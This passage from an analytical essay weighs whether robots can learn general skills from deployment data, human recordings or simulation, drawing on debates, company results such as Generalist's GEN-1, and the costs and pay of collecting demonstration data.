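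*Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science Robotics* alongside Goldberg's editorial, reports on a debate that Goldberg moderated at a robotics conference in Atlanta in May 2025. The six speakers had to defend assigned positions before giving their own opinions, so their opening arguments are deliberately one-sided. According to the blog post *Will Data Solve Robotics?* (2025), all six respected hybrid approaches.

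Daniela Rus, Russ Tedrake and Animesh Garg argued for data. Rus, who directs MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, said that physical models work in controlled settings but fail outside them. Her group records volunteers cooking while sensors track their movements, gaze and fingertip pressure. But she didn't think copying language models would be enough, and favoured other kinds of model that need less data.

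Tedrake, also at MIT, described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations from more tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers once had to program by hand, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*. Garg, from Georgia Tech, argued that data gives a fragmented field a common foundation and that researchers need experiments before they can find elegant theories. MIT CSAIL places him in the middle of the debate because he also recommended combining data with models of physics.

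Leslie Kaelbling, Aude Billard and Frank Park argued the other side. Kaelbling, a third MIT professor, warned that systems without an underlying model can work until they suddenly fail. She said intelligence combines data and prior knowledge, which leaves open how much of each a robot needs. Billard, from the Swiss university EPFL, thought simply collecting more data was wasteful, since a model learns only from data that differs from what it has already been trained on. Park, from Seoul National University, objected to the cost of the data and computing. He also pointed out that a robot that copes with 99% of situations could still cause a disaster in the remaining 1%.

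Tedrake's apple example is the most direct challenge to Goldberg's plan. If robots learn to recover from mistakes as their training data grows, companies may not need to build as much of that ability by hand. Billard's point also counts against the plan, because a robot chosen for its predictable job will encounter fewer new situations.

Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence rejects the focus on single jobs more openly. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, he notes that more than a decade ago, robots could clean a whole house if a person controlled them remotely. He concludes that robots have always been limited more by their intelligence than by their bodies, and says the industry has long worked by building companies around single tasks. The remotely controlled robots show that a capable controller could get a lot from existing machines, but Goldberg's plan tries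 to solve the separate problem of how to pay for that controller.

### What has changed since the editorial

Goldberg's comparison used the best robot dataset he knew of in 2025, which held one year of data, and others soon passed it. *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, from IBM, reports that the data company Scale AI collected more than 100,000 hours of real-world robotics data that year. That is about 11 years of data, which reduces Goldberg's ratio from roughly 100,000 to one to about 9,000 to one. A later dataset of half a million hours brings it below 2,000 to one. Ambi's 22 years of data would also have exceeded the dataset Goldberg used, but he evidently didn't count them, presumably because they all come from handling packages.

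His doubts about video may also need revising. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that its models became able to transfer skills from videos of people to robots as they grew larger. This weakens the case for treating human video as a distant prospect, though it doesn't mean that all 35,000 years of YouTube video are useful.

In February 2026, the company said that partners were already using its general-purpose models to solve real-world problems. If the developer's account of its own product holds up, companies could start with a general model and adapt it to a customer's task, with less of the conventional engineering that Goldberg recommends. They would still have to find a first job in which the robot's work is worth more than its mistakes cost.

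## The case that working robots yield little useful data

Chris Paxton, the roboticist who writes It Can Think, agrees that working robots bring in revenue but doubts that their data is very useful. In his 2026 essay *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*, he argues that customers need a robot that succeeds roughly 97% to 99.9% of the time, and that the easiest way to achieve this is to constrain the task. A robot with a tightly constrained task rarely encounters anything new, so its recordings do little to prepare it for the next task. If he is right, a fleet could grow for years without its robots becoming much more versatile, and Goldberg's route from one job to the next would stall.

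The jobs companies choose fit the pattern. Paxton lists placing rigid parts, turning packages the right way round, packing boxes and folding clothes. For each, developers can collect data in a controlled setting until more examples stop helping. He also mentions a Sanctuary AI robot that inserts plugs. If the surroundings are fixed, developers can cover the few possible situations before installation, and a small policy is enough. A robot like this could be a good product for an assembly line, but it doesn't need a data flywheel and wouldn't contribute useful data to one.

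### Why one task teaches little about the next

Paxton illustrates the variety of physical work by counting the numbers needed to describe a two-armed mobile robot. Its torso has a position on the floor (two numbers), a direction and a height. Each hand needs six numbers for its position and orientation, and each gripper needs one for how far it is open. That makes 4 + 12 + 2 = 18. Every loose object adds six more. If each number can take only ten values, the number of possible situations with $N$ objects is

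$$10^{18+6N}$$

One object gives $10^{24}$ situations, five give $10^{48}$, and ten give $10^{78}$, which is close to the number of atoms in the known universe. A billion robots that each recorded ten new situations a second would need about three million years to go through even the first figure, which Paxton calls manageable, one by one.

The count overstates the difficulty, and Paxton accepts that only a small part of this space is useful. It includes impossible situations, such as a mug hovering in mid-air, and a policy that can grasp a mug in one place can usually grasp it a centimetre to the left. The problem also applies equally to teleoperation and simulation, since no method could cover $10^{48}$ situations. The count is therefore better evidence for collecting varied data than against collecting it from working robots.

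Kyle Vedder of Physical Intelligence makes a similar argument in a shorter post that Paxton cites. *Moneyball for Physical AI*, an essay on what robot data is worth, reports his objection that the places willing to pay for early robots are naturally the ones where little varies. A packing robot's ten-thousandth box, for example, may be much like its first. Language models didn't have this problem. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder calls web crawling a "novelty pump" because almost every new page contained something new once developers had removed duplicates.

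The web comparison also partly supports the opposing view, that working robots yield useful data. Most of what developers crawled was useless, and Vedder notes that cleaning reduced one collection from 6.1 terabytes to 750 gigabytes, about an eighth of its original size. Robot companies could likewise discard most of their recordings and still benefit, as long as recording is cheap and some of the work is varied.

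### How quickly failures run out

A robot also has less to learn from its existing job as it improves, because it fails less often. Suppose each robot makes 60 attempts an hour. A fleet of $n$ robots with a success rate of $p$ then produces

$$F = 60\,n\,(1-p)$$

failures an hour. One robot at 99% produces 0.6, or one failure every 100 minutes. At 99.9% it produces 0.06, or one every 17 hours. The fleet would have to grow tenfold to keep the same supply of failures. If it doubled every year, as in Davidson and Hadshar's estimate, that would take a little over three years.

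Paxton uses a Xiaomi robot that fits self-tapping nuts to show how slow progress can be. Its success rate rose from 90.2% to 98% in about four months, so its failures fell from 98 to 20 per 1,000 attempts. If failures kept falling by the same proportion each month, the robot would reach 99.9% in another seven or eight months. Paxton's argument suggests it would take longer, because useful failures become harder to find and a policy often needs many examples of a rare problem to learn to handle it.

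A shortage of failures is mostly a problem for small fleets. Suppose a failure happens once in 100,000 attempts and developers need 100 examples to fix it. A single robot would have to work continuously for 19 years to supply them, but 1,000 robots would take a week. Adding robots does less to fix a lack of variety, because more robots doing the same job will mainly find rarer versions of the same problems.

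Paxton considers driving the best case for learning from use, because this one task is valuable enough to justify collecting almost unlimited data. Even so, he points out that Tesla's driving data didn't produce a working robotaxi by itself. Tesla put drivers in its robotaxis in cities such as Austin, which in effect gave it intervention data.

*Moneyball for Physical AI* compares deployment data to an oil well that produces most when it is new. It models the value of $n$ recorded attempts as

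$$U(n)=U_0+\Delta U\,(1-e^{-n/n_c})$$

where $U_0$ is the starting value, $\Delta U$ is the most that further recordings could add, and $n_c$ is larger for more varied tasks. After $3n_c$ attempts, the company has already had 95% of the possible gain. The essay doesn't fit this curve to robot data, so it illustrates the argument without testing it.

The same essay quotes a rule of thumb that companies can start deploying a robot at 95% success, with people handling the errors, but make a profit only at 99.5%. At 60 attempts an hour, the robot fails three times an hour at 95% success and 0.3 times an hour at 99.5%. It therefore produces the most failures to learn from while it is losing money, which weakens Goldberg's case that a company can get its data at almost no extra cost.

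The essay goes too far in giving routine successes no value. Chef Robotics, which makes food-assembly robots, reports that training on successful runs raised a robot's success rate at making burgers from 75% to 91.3%. But that robot had plenty of room to improve, and the same recordings might add much less for one that already succeeds 99% of the time.

### Unreliable policies in reliable systems

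*A Humble Pivot for Physical Artificial Intelligence* (Wulfmeier, 2026) describes how the warehouse-robot company Nomagic, where Wulfmeier is chief scientist, surrounds its learned models with conventional control software. The software catches the models' failures, so Nomagic can use a model in paid work while the model's own success rate is still well below what customers need.

Suppose a robot attempts 60 tasks an hour, its model fails at 5% of them, and its software corrects 98% of those failures. The customer gets 99.9% success, but the developer still records three model failures an hour, 50 times as many as from a model that is 99.9% reliable by itself. The software can only correct a failure if it notices it in time, which may be harder for a badly seated screw than for a dropped package.

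Remote staff can do the same job. Physical Intelligence published an account by Ultra, whose robots pack online orders in customers' warehouses. One robot worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. People step in when Ultra's robots get stuck, and these interventions become training data. The work is also fairly varied, involving different items, soft packaging and customers' own machinery.

Constraining the task can also be a poor commercial choice. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot-vacuum company iRobot, warns in *Tips For Building and Deploying Robots* that changing a customer's site to suit the robot ruins the customer's return on investment. Robots that must work in unmodified sites will encounter more variety.

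These replies weaken the first two steps of Paxton's argument. Wulfmeier goes further and argues that developers can only achieve reliability above 99.9% through deployment, because nobody can predict all the rare cases. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, similarly caution that a task can look solved in a demonstration and still be brittle in real use.

But a robot can become excellent at one job without learning much about others, so Wulfmeier and Paxton could both be right. Nomagic plans to test transfer by adapting its models to a new gripper for shoeboxes. Wulfmeier calls this a first direct test but gives no result yet. Success would show transfer only between two ways of handling goods in a warehouse.

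### Homes, farms and mixed fleets

Paxton makes an exception for homes, which give robots a steady supply of new situations. A remote operator can take over when a home robot gets stuck, but Paxton considers this a very difficult way to collect the right data. The operator fixes the one problem and the work continues, so nobody explores the many similar ways the robot could have failed.

Home users may also accept less reliable robots. Jang (2026), in *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics*, expects people to first tolerate interesting but not very useful robots in homes, with a few thousand enthusiasts as early users. If 3,000 home robots each attempted ten jobs a day and failed at one, they would produce 3,000 failures a day in 3,000 different homes. A factory fleet with a 99.9% success rate would need about 2,100 robots, each making 60 attempts an hour around the clock, to produce as many failures,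 and those failures would be much more alike.

Farms can be unpredictable as well. Sood (2026), in *Simulation Didn't Teach us This*, draws on eight years of data from the agricultural robots made by his company, Burro. The robots have run into sensor interference, changing greenhouse conditions and other problems that no simulation predicted. This data is useful for teaching robots to find their way around, but probably less useful for teaching them to fold a towel.

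A fleet spread across many narrow jobs might provide the varied data that each job lacks. In the eight-task experiment by Wang and colleagues, the shared policy improved most on tasks that took three to five minutes. But the researchers chose the tasks, and the policy improved on ones it had practised. A stronger test would check whether experience with eight tasks makes a ninth easier to learn.

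Physical Intelligence has come close to running such a test with working robots. Adding laundry-folding data from its partner Weave to pretraining halved how often people had to intervene, but the robots were again folding laundry. The company doesn't report whether the same data helped Ultra's robots pack boxes. A positive result there would be much better evidence against Paxton, because the two jobs involve different objects and goals.

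Evan Beard, who runs the robot maker Standard Bots, expects companies to gradually automate work with more varied tasks and surroundings. In the newsletter Not Boring, he calls this "climbing the gradient of variability". *Moneyball for Physical AI* replies that this pays only if the range of possible jobs grows faster than the engineering costs of adding them. It recommends tracking the cost of setting up each new task. If the tenth costs as much as the second, data from the earlier tasks isn't helping much.

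### Robots sent out to explore

Reliability and novelty mostly stop conflicting if nobody depends on the robot's work, because developers can then choose tasks the robot often gets wrong. Paxton recommends either finding an environment with a constant variety of tasks or employing a team that keeps inventing new ones.

Researchers have trained robots on their own experience before. *The Three Eras of Robot Learning* (2026) describes "arm farms", rooms full of robot arms that practised grasping and pushing objects by trial and error. They were expensive and needed a lot of maintenance, but they showed that physical experience could train behaviour that generalises.

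The choice of task matters because very easy tasks teach little, while a robot may make no progress at all on very hard ones. On the podcast Automated, Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence discusses the "zone of proximal development", a term from child psychology for what a learner can do with help but not yet alone. A rough way to see the advantage of harder tasks is to calculate how much information a pass-or-fail result contains:

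$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The result is 1 bit per attempt at a success rate of 50%, 0.08 bits at 99% and 0.011 bits at 99.9%, so one attempt at 50% yields as much information as nearly 90 at 99.9%. This measure leaves out the rest of the recording, such as how the robot moved and what went wrong. Counting failures instead favours exploration even more. At 60 attempts an hour, a robot with a 50% success rate fails 30 times, as often as 500 robots at 99.9% combined.

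Exploring robots earn nothing, though, and usually need people to reset the scene and set new tasks. Their data could still improve commercial robots, but until commercial robots earn enough to pay for a larger exploring fleet, the money would have to come from investors or another business.

### Could scale solve the problem anyway?

Despite all this, Paxton expects scale to solve the problem eventually, though he warns that it might take a while. The number of robots is growing every year, and he thinks developers will be able to build general-purpose robots from the robots' combined data even if each deployment adds little. This will only work if the robots do interesting things and companies can use and share the data.

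Sharing data may be the harder condition to meet, since a company that sees its data as an advantage has little reason to give it to competitors. If Paxton is right that the early data doesn't improve the robots' general abilities enough to drive sales, the fleet would also have to grow for other reasons first, such as cheaper robots or strong demand for narrow jobs.

Jang doubts that developers need to wait for such a fleet. He used to think home robots would require millions of hours of teleoperated data from customers' homes. He now believes robots can learn most of what they need from other sources, including video from wearable cameras, followed by a small amount of training on the robot itself.

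## The case for training robots before they are deployed

A developer that can teach a robot its job before selling it has no cold-start problem, because the first customer gets a robot that already works. Companies are trying to do this with recordings of people and with simulation. Binder argues more generally that an AI able to do every remote job should also be able to run a robot.

### Recordings of people

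The best result reported so far comes from Generalist, a Californian company founded in 2024. In April 2026 it announced GEN-1, a model pretrained on half a million hours of data from people wearing low-cost recording devices. None of the pretraining data comes from robots. For each new task, Generalist adds about one hour of robot data, from which the model has to learn both the task and how to control the robot's body.

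Generalist reports average success rates of 99% for GEN-1, 64% for its predecessor GEN-0, and 19% for a version of GEN-0 without pretraining. These averages match the only three tasks for which it gives separate figures:

| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

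The clearest evidence for pretraining is the rise from 19% to 64%, because the model is otherwise the same. The rise from 64% to 99% could have several causes, since GEN-1 had more data and computing power than GEN-0, better algorithms, and reinforcement learning from the robot's own attempts. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier models, and can work faster than the people who demonstrated the task, which copying alone wouldn't achieve. It is unclear whether the robot's practice counts towards the hour of robot data.

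Generalist also filmed long runs on six tasks. Without help, its robots folded 86 T-shirts in a row, packed more than 100 phones, folded more than 200 boxes, serviced vacuums more than 200 times and packed blocks more than 1,800 times. They also sorted car parts into kits for over an hour. A robot with a 99% success rate would complete 200 attempts in a row only about 13% of the time, so either these robots were better than 99% or the company showed its best runs. The run of 1,800 block packings is too long to be plausibly explained by luck, so the true success rate on that task must be well above 99%. But these runs mostly show that a robot can keep repeating one job, which is different from coping with a customer's building.

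The company acknowledges that some tasks it tried fell short of 99%, though it doesn't name them, and that some jobs would need greater reliability or speed. It also warns that the robot's improvised recoveries can be a liability when a customer doesn't want them.

All these figures come from Generalist. The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026) attributes them to the company. Elite Robots (2026) repeats some of them in a press release, but it worked with Generalist on the project. Nobody outside the company and its partners appears to have published a test.

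In August 2026, Generalist followed this with GEN-1.5. According to tbreak, the model can attempt a task after 3 to 12 seconds of a single demonstration, with no further training. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes the tasks as simple and short, and IoT Tech News reports modest success rates on ten of them.

A fleet of a thousand robots working 100 hours a week would record half a million hours in only five weeks. But people can already do almost any job, so a company that records them can choose varied work from the start, as long as it can pay for the recordings.

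### Simulation

Simulation already works well for walking. Understanding AI reports that Figure had a virtual copy of its humanoid try to walk millions of times, which produced years of experience in a few hours. The real robot could then walk. Skild trained a model for the equivalent of 1,000 years in simulation, and the model could control a four-legged robot even after engineers sawed the robot's legs in half.

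Walking suits simulation because the robot mostly touches the world with its feet, and falling over is easy to detect. Developers can also vary the ground in thousands of ways, so the real floor is just one more variation. Handling objects depends much more on the details of contact. In the 2017 hammering experiment, the virtual robot learned an awkward grip that probably wouldn't have worked in reality, partly because the simulator didn't model friction accurately. Cloth and liquids are even harder, since they change shape as the robot moves them. Engineers call the difference between simulation and reality the sim-to-real gap.

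In *MolmoB0T* (2026), the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used a very large and varied set of simulated demonstrations to try to close the gap for handling objects. Each demonstration starts in a ready-made indoor scene. The software adds objects and randomly changes the lighting, surfaces, friction and camera positions. A scripted planner then picks a grasp from a list, excluding any that would hit something or are out of reach, and moves the arm. If the object slips, the planner tries again, so the recordings also show how to recover from a mistake.

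Ai2 produced 1.7 million demonstrations in simulation, totaling 5,704 hours across 94,200 environments. At the paper's estimate of $2 to $5 per hour of robot data, the set cost roughly $11,000 to $29,000 to generate. The simulation ran no faster than real time. Each chip produced a little under an hour of usable data per hour, equivalent to about 2.6 human demonstrators by the paper's estimate. But a company can rent thousands of chips much more easily than it can hire thousands of operators.

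Ai2 tested the resulting models on a real robot arm without giving them any real robot data. In a kitchen, a workroom, a bedroom and an office, its main model moved the right object to the right place in 79.2% of 120 trials. $\pi_{0.5}$, a Physical Intelligence model trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data, succeeded in 39.2%. When Ai2 trained a model with the older $\pi_0$ design on its simulated demonstrations, the success rate was only 46.5%, so much of the main model's advantage seems to come from its newer design rather than the data.

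Door opening transferred less well to the real robot. A specialised model opened 77.7% of doors in simulation, but the real robot grasped the handle in four of nine trials and opened the door in only two. Hardware faults interfered with the test, and nine trials are too few for a reliable estimate.

Ranjay Krishna, who co-supervised the project, told Understanding AI that his team was betting on diversity to overcome the sim-to-real gap. The paper's tests only partly support this. For picking up objects, more demonstrations helped, but spreading the same number over more environments made little difference. Training on more types of object improved results in simulation, but real-world performance soon levelled off. These results also complicate Paxton's case for varied data, although picking something up is a basic skill that may need less variety than most jobs.

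Ai2 limited the project to rigid objects and hinged or sliding ones, such as doors and drawers. It left out cloth and tasks that depend on precise contact. Some tasks are also too complicated for engineers to script a demonstration. The paper also acknowledges that a robot may need data from its actual workplace, including its own failures and human corrections, before it is reliable enough to deploy. A success rate of 79.2% is far below the 97% or more that Paxton thinks customers require. Most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed were less optimistic about simulation than Krishna and Pathak.

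### Learning a task from one video

Skild's model S1, announced in August 2026, can attempt a new task after seeing one video of a person doing it. Skild AI's *Introducing S1* explains that during pretraining, the model learns what to do only from a demonstration, which may show a different room or a different body. The model therefore has to infer the demonstrator's goal. In one test, a robot began potting a plant 11 minutes after staff started recording the video.

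Skild trained two kinds of model on the same data, one instructed by video and the other by text. At 100,000 hours of data, the video model succeeded in 66% of steps on unfamiliar tasks, against 9% for the text model. The text model needed about 380 demonstrations of a new task to match the video model, but reached 86% after 2,000.

The 66% figure is the success rate for each step, not for the whole task, and people intervened after failures so that the robot could attempt the remaining steps. If each step succeeded independently at that rate, a robot would finish a ten-step task without help less than 2% of the time. Skild also used its own tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat because the company released neither the model nor a paper (van Weelie, 2026, *Skild AI launches S1*).

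S1 is also weak evidence for simulation specifically, because Skild combines simulation with teleoperation, handheld grippers and video of people, and doesn't give the proportions. Skild argues that relying on any one of these sources is short-sighted, since video is plentiful but far removed from the robot, while teleoperation data is scarce but closer to it.

Skild estimates that ordinary post-training needs tens to hundreds of hours of data from the conditions in which the robot will work to produce a robust policy for a moderately complex task, whereas Generalist claims to need about one hour. Their tasks differ, and each company has a product to promote. If Skild's estimate is closer to the truth for most jobs, robots already at work would be a natural source of that data.

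### An AI that can do every remote job

Binder argues that robot skill will follow from general AI. An AI that could do all remote jobs, including mechanical engineering and animation, would need spatial reasoning, physical prediction, real-time control and the ability to keep learning. He writes that an AI with these abilities would have what it needs to operate machinery.

Like Hausman, Binder thinks existing machines are good enough if they have a good enough controller. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control. Language models can already direct robot arms and fly drones, although Binder credits much of the finer control in today's robots to training on recordings of people operating robots remotely.

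The argument depends on what counts as a remote job. Teleoperating a robot is one, so an AI that can do every remote job can operate a robot by definition. That leaves open how the AI would learn to do so, and if it needed a vast amount of robot data, a shortage would delay AGI itself. Without teleoperation, Binder needs the stronger claim that skills from other remote work would transfer to controlling a body. That is less certain, because understanding a physical task doesn't guarantee the ability to perform it, just as an engineer can understand how a violin produces sound and still be unable to play one.

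Even so, a person new to teleoperation doesn't need 100,000 years of practice. If AI could learn new physical tasks as efficiently as people do, a short period of training on each robot might be enough. GEN-1.5 and S1 show early signs of this kind of learning, but both were pretrained on large amounts of physical data, so they don't show that an AI trained on office work could do the same.

### The sense of touch

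The strongest objection to all of these approaches concerns touch. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks points out that a human hand has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, about 1,000 of them in each fingertip. He describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long, even though she could still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles.

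Brooks then argues that learning from raw data worked for speech, images and text because engineers had already found ways to record and transmit the information that people need. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a voice signal a listener must hear. No comparable technology exists for touch, so videos of people lighting matches leave out much of what guides their fingers, however many videos are collected.

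Brooks also thinks developers are teaching robots the wrong thing. A policy usually just reacts to the latest sensor readings, while people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. His company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

Binder replies that simple hands can do a great deal. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid, cable-operated fingers and no sense of touch. The match experiment partly supports him, since the woman did eventually light the match. But the people in both examples had years of experience of touch, which a robot trained on video has never had. Losing feeling in the fingertips doesn't erase what someone has learned about how objects behave.

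Binder also replies that factories could change the work to suit robots. A robot doesn't need to grip a drill if engineers can mount the drill on its arm. This argument is convincing for new factories, but less so for repairing old machinery or caring for people.

GEN-1's results weaken Brooks's objection but don't refute it. Digitec's *Robot folds laundry, packs parcels* describes Generalist's recording devices as wearable grippers that capture images and tiny movements. The wearer can feel some of what the gripper is doing, so touch influences the recorded movements even if the recording has no separate touch signal. GEN-1's results suggest that a robot can pack phones and fold boxes without anything like a human fingertip. Brooks accepts that folding towels requires little touch or precision, so his objection may mainly concern which jobs robots can learn.

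Some companies are trying to build better hands. Genesis AI (2026) announced a robot hand modelled closely on a human one, with a matching glove for recording people. Its evidence was a video of robots cooking, bundling wires and solving a Rubik's Cube. The video shows that the robots can do these tasks at least once, but not how often they fail.

The objection also applies to the deployment-data flywheel. Robots without touch sensors would collect no more touch data than videos do, however many were deployed. A fleet with good sensors could record what happens when a screw catches or a plug meets resistance, which ordinary video can't capture. That would be a good reason to value deployment data, but only after someone had built robot hands with those sensors.

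### What a fleet would still contribute

If developers can train robots well enough before deployment, working will only refine skills the robots already have. Suppose GEN-1's one hour of robot data were enough for any ordinary job. A single robot working around the clock could collect the data for 1,000 jobs in six weeks, and a fleet of 10,000 would make little difference to what the model could learn. Progress would depend on recordings, simulation and computing power, all of which a company can buy before it has any customers.

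Robots would still improve with use. Generalist uses reinforcement learning to make its robots faster, and Skild plans to feed experience from working robots back into pretraining. But a company with a large fleet would have less of an advantage over a newcomer, because the newcomer's robots could reach a useful level of skill without a large fleet.

Fleet growth could also start sooner, because training before deployment would supply the skilled robots that Davidson and Hadshar assume for their yearly doubling. Manufacturing or demand would then limit growth. But pretrained robots might be good at packing boxes and poor at assembling gearboxes. They could then fill warehouse jobs without being able to build more robots, and the jobs that matter most to an industrial explosion might still require deployment data.

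## Who makes the first demonstrations, and what they cost

A company that wants to train its robots before selling them has to pay people to record demonstrations. Doing so is one way around the cold-start problem, which Deepak Pathak calls the chicken-and-egg problem. Understanding AI suggests that the first company to find a scalable way to collect data without commercial robots could have a big advantage.

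Little demonstration data is available for free. ABC-130K, the largest openly available dataset of robots performing tasks, contains 3,500 hours of demonstrations, which one full-time worker could record in less than two years.

### Three ways to record a task

Teleoperated recordings match what a robot's joints can do, because they come from the robot itself. Potter notes that teleoperation is expensive, because every operator needs a robot, and clumsy, because operators often can't feel what the robot is touching. Handheld grippers and gloves let people demonstrate tasks without a robot while moving roughly as a robot would. *EgoLive* (2026), which introduces a dataset of head-camera video, points out that handheld grippers usually suit one type of robot and transfer less easily to others. A head-mounted camera leaves the hands free but records only video, so software has to estimate how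 the hands moved and translate that into commands for a machine with different joints.

*Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much footage people produce by teleoperation and with a head-height camera. *DexViTac* (2026) timed a wearable device with touch sensors. Market prices come from *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* ("Ten yuan an hour, and she sold herself to the robots"), an article by Yi (易, 2026) in the Chinese business publication Huxiu. The dollar figures assume seven yuan to the dollar.

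| | Teleoperated robot | Gripper or glove | Head-mounted camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of an hour of data in China | 500–1,000 yuan ($70–$140) | 100–300 yuan ($14–$43) | 100–300 yuan ($14–$43) |
| Output of one person | 14 minutes of footage an hour | About 90% of bare-handed speed | 45 minutes of footage an hour |
| What it misses | What the operator would feel | A match with other robots' hands; touch, unless the device has sensors | Force, touch and the robot's own movements |

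Teleoperation produced so little footage per person partly because it occupied two people at a time. People also finish a task faster with their own hands, so the gap in completed demonstrations is larger than the gap in footage. Teleoperation yielded 38 demonstrations per person-hour, compared with 214 by hand. *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) likewise found people about five times faster without the robot. Some tasks rarely succeed by remote control. In *ImMimic* (2025), operators hammering with two kinds of robot hand succeeded in at most 30% of attempts.

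Cheap footage only saves money if robots learn as much from it as from teleoperation. Lee and colleagues wrote software that replaces the person in a video with a robot and estimates the matching joint commands. A policy trained on 1.9 person-hours of converted video succeeded in 58 of 112 attempts to put objects in a container, while one trained on 5.3 person-hours of teleoperation succeeded in 53. *EgoLoAF* (2026) reports a similar result for a humanoid on four tasks that combined walking with handling objects. Training on head-camera demonstrations gave a score of 73.1, and training on the same number of video frames from teleoperation gave 74.4.

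Lee and colleagues' software still depended on teleoperation, because they trained it on recordings of real robots. One of their two robots failed every time it had to slip its fingers behind the handle of an air fryer, a movement missing from those recordings. They also acknowledge that even a perfect copy of a hand's shape doesn't specify how firmly the robot should grip.

Developers throw away much of the data they collect. In *SiMDex* (2026), which trained a two-armed robot for industrial assembly, the researchers discarded about half of the raw teleoperated recordings, largely because operators made mistakes while learning the controls. Ravi Rajalingam, founder of the data company Objectways, finds only about half of head-camera footage usable, according to *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* (Yang, 2026). In The Business Times' *Why the robot data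 gold rush is on borrowed time*, Albert Causo of Hand Plus Robotics estimates that at most five minutes of each hour is usable, because video mostly helps a robot find and approach an object. If he is right, an hour of useful data costs at least 1,200 yuan, more than the going rate for teleoperation. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that he is too pessimistic about simple tasks.

### What $118 an hour pays for

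Silicon Valley Robotics Center's *State of Robotics 2026* (2026) puts the full cost of an hour of labelled, teleoperated data for a standard pick-and-place task at $118 in March 2026, down from about $340 in early 2024. The trade press quotes the $118 figure, but the center sells data collection, so it has a reason to make the service look affordable.

A price of $118 for an hour of demonstrations is hard to reconcile with the pace that Lee and colleagues measured. At 14 minutes of demonstrations per person-hour, an hour of demonstrations takes 4.3 person-hours, which leaves about $27 per person-hour, including the cost of the robot. The center's own report gives operator rates of $22 to $55 an hour in India, the Philippines and Eastern Europe, and $65 to $120 for specialists in the United States. A company could reach $118 only with cheap labour or much more productive operators.

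*What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* (2026), a newsletter analysis, estimates the cost of recording robot data in China from what the robot maker AgiBot told visiting reporters. In June 2025, one busy station at AgiBot's data facility recorded about 200 clips a day, or 36 minutes of data. Across the building, the average was only 6.6 minutes per robot per day, since some robots were broken, idle or waiting for staff to rebuild the scene. Every robot needed at least one operator. By this estimate, an hour of data cost 740 to 890 yuan at the busy station's pace and roughly 4,000 to 4,800 yuan at the average, excluding rent, labelling and inspection.

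The higher figure is uncertain because it combines press reports from different months and assumes that AgiBot had released nearly everything it had recorded. But even the lower figure is most of the selling price. If the average is roughly right, many centres are losing money on each hour, and according to the newsletter, most of the buyers bearing this risk are spending public funds.

### Who is recording, and how much

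The Chinese state owns many of the teleoperation centres. *Why hundreds of people in L.A. are strapping cameras on their bodies* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) counted more than 40 in March. Zhang (2026) reports in *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* that by the end of June China had over 70 robot training grounds in operation and 46 more planned or under construction. One centre in Beijing, with more than 150 robots, had delivered nearly 30,000 hours of data and reported that over 95% of it met the required standard. An industry estimate put the national total at about 500,000 hours.

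These centres are also an important market for robots. The robot maker Leju sold 577 of its main humanoids in 2025, and data collection accounted for 45% of the revenue. So deployment is already producing some training data, although many of the robots are deployed to be taught.

Companies that record people without a robot are collecting data faster. Generalist, which was founded in 2024 and uses wearable grippers, had half a million hours by April 2026, so it must have averaged over 4,000 a week. Micro1, a Californian data company, receives more than 160,000 hours of head-camera video a month from about 4,000 people in 71 countries, so it could match Generalist's total in just over three months. Scale AI took most of 2025 to collect 100,000 hours, and that included teleoperation. Mifeng, which AgiBot incubated, reported a total of over a million hours in August 2026. The retailer JD plans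 to collect 10 million hours in two years with up to 600,000 people, or about 17 hours each.

Some companies recruit people who already do the work. On 19 March 2026, DoorDash launched Tasks, an app that pays its couriers to film chores, such as washing at least five dishes and holding each clean one up to the camera. On 28 May, the startup Shift offered to clean any New York apartment for free, with cameras under the brims of the cleaners' caps. The offer may have been a publicity stunt, since Shift's website called it temporary. Memories.ai, which also hires gig workers to film themselves, says its customers include three leading AI laboratories (Shao, 2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*).

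### Pay, conditions and consent

Pay varies widely. Someone in Los Angeles can earn $80 for recording two hours of footage. In Jakarta, someone who records five or six hours a day at their normal job can earn up to $187 a month, or about $1.50 an hour over 22 working days. Yi describes a Chinese garment factory that pays workers an extra 10 yuan ($1.40) an hour to wear a camera while they sew.

Advertised rates can also be misleading. Staff at Mifeng had told reporters that its platform would pay 45 yuan an hour, but Yi found that the basic rate was 20 yuan per accepted hour of footage, with bonuses for people who recorded more in a day. She earned less than 10 yuan for about half an hour of tasks such as wiping tables. Recorders also had to rent the equipment for 19 to 39 yuan a day. At the basic rate, someone paying the higher rent would need about two hours of accepted footage just to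 cover it.

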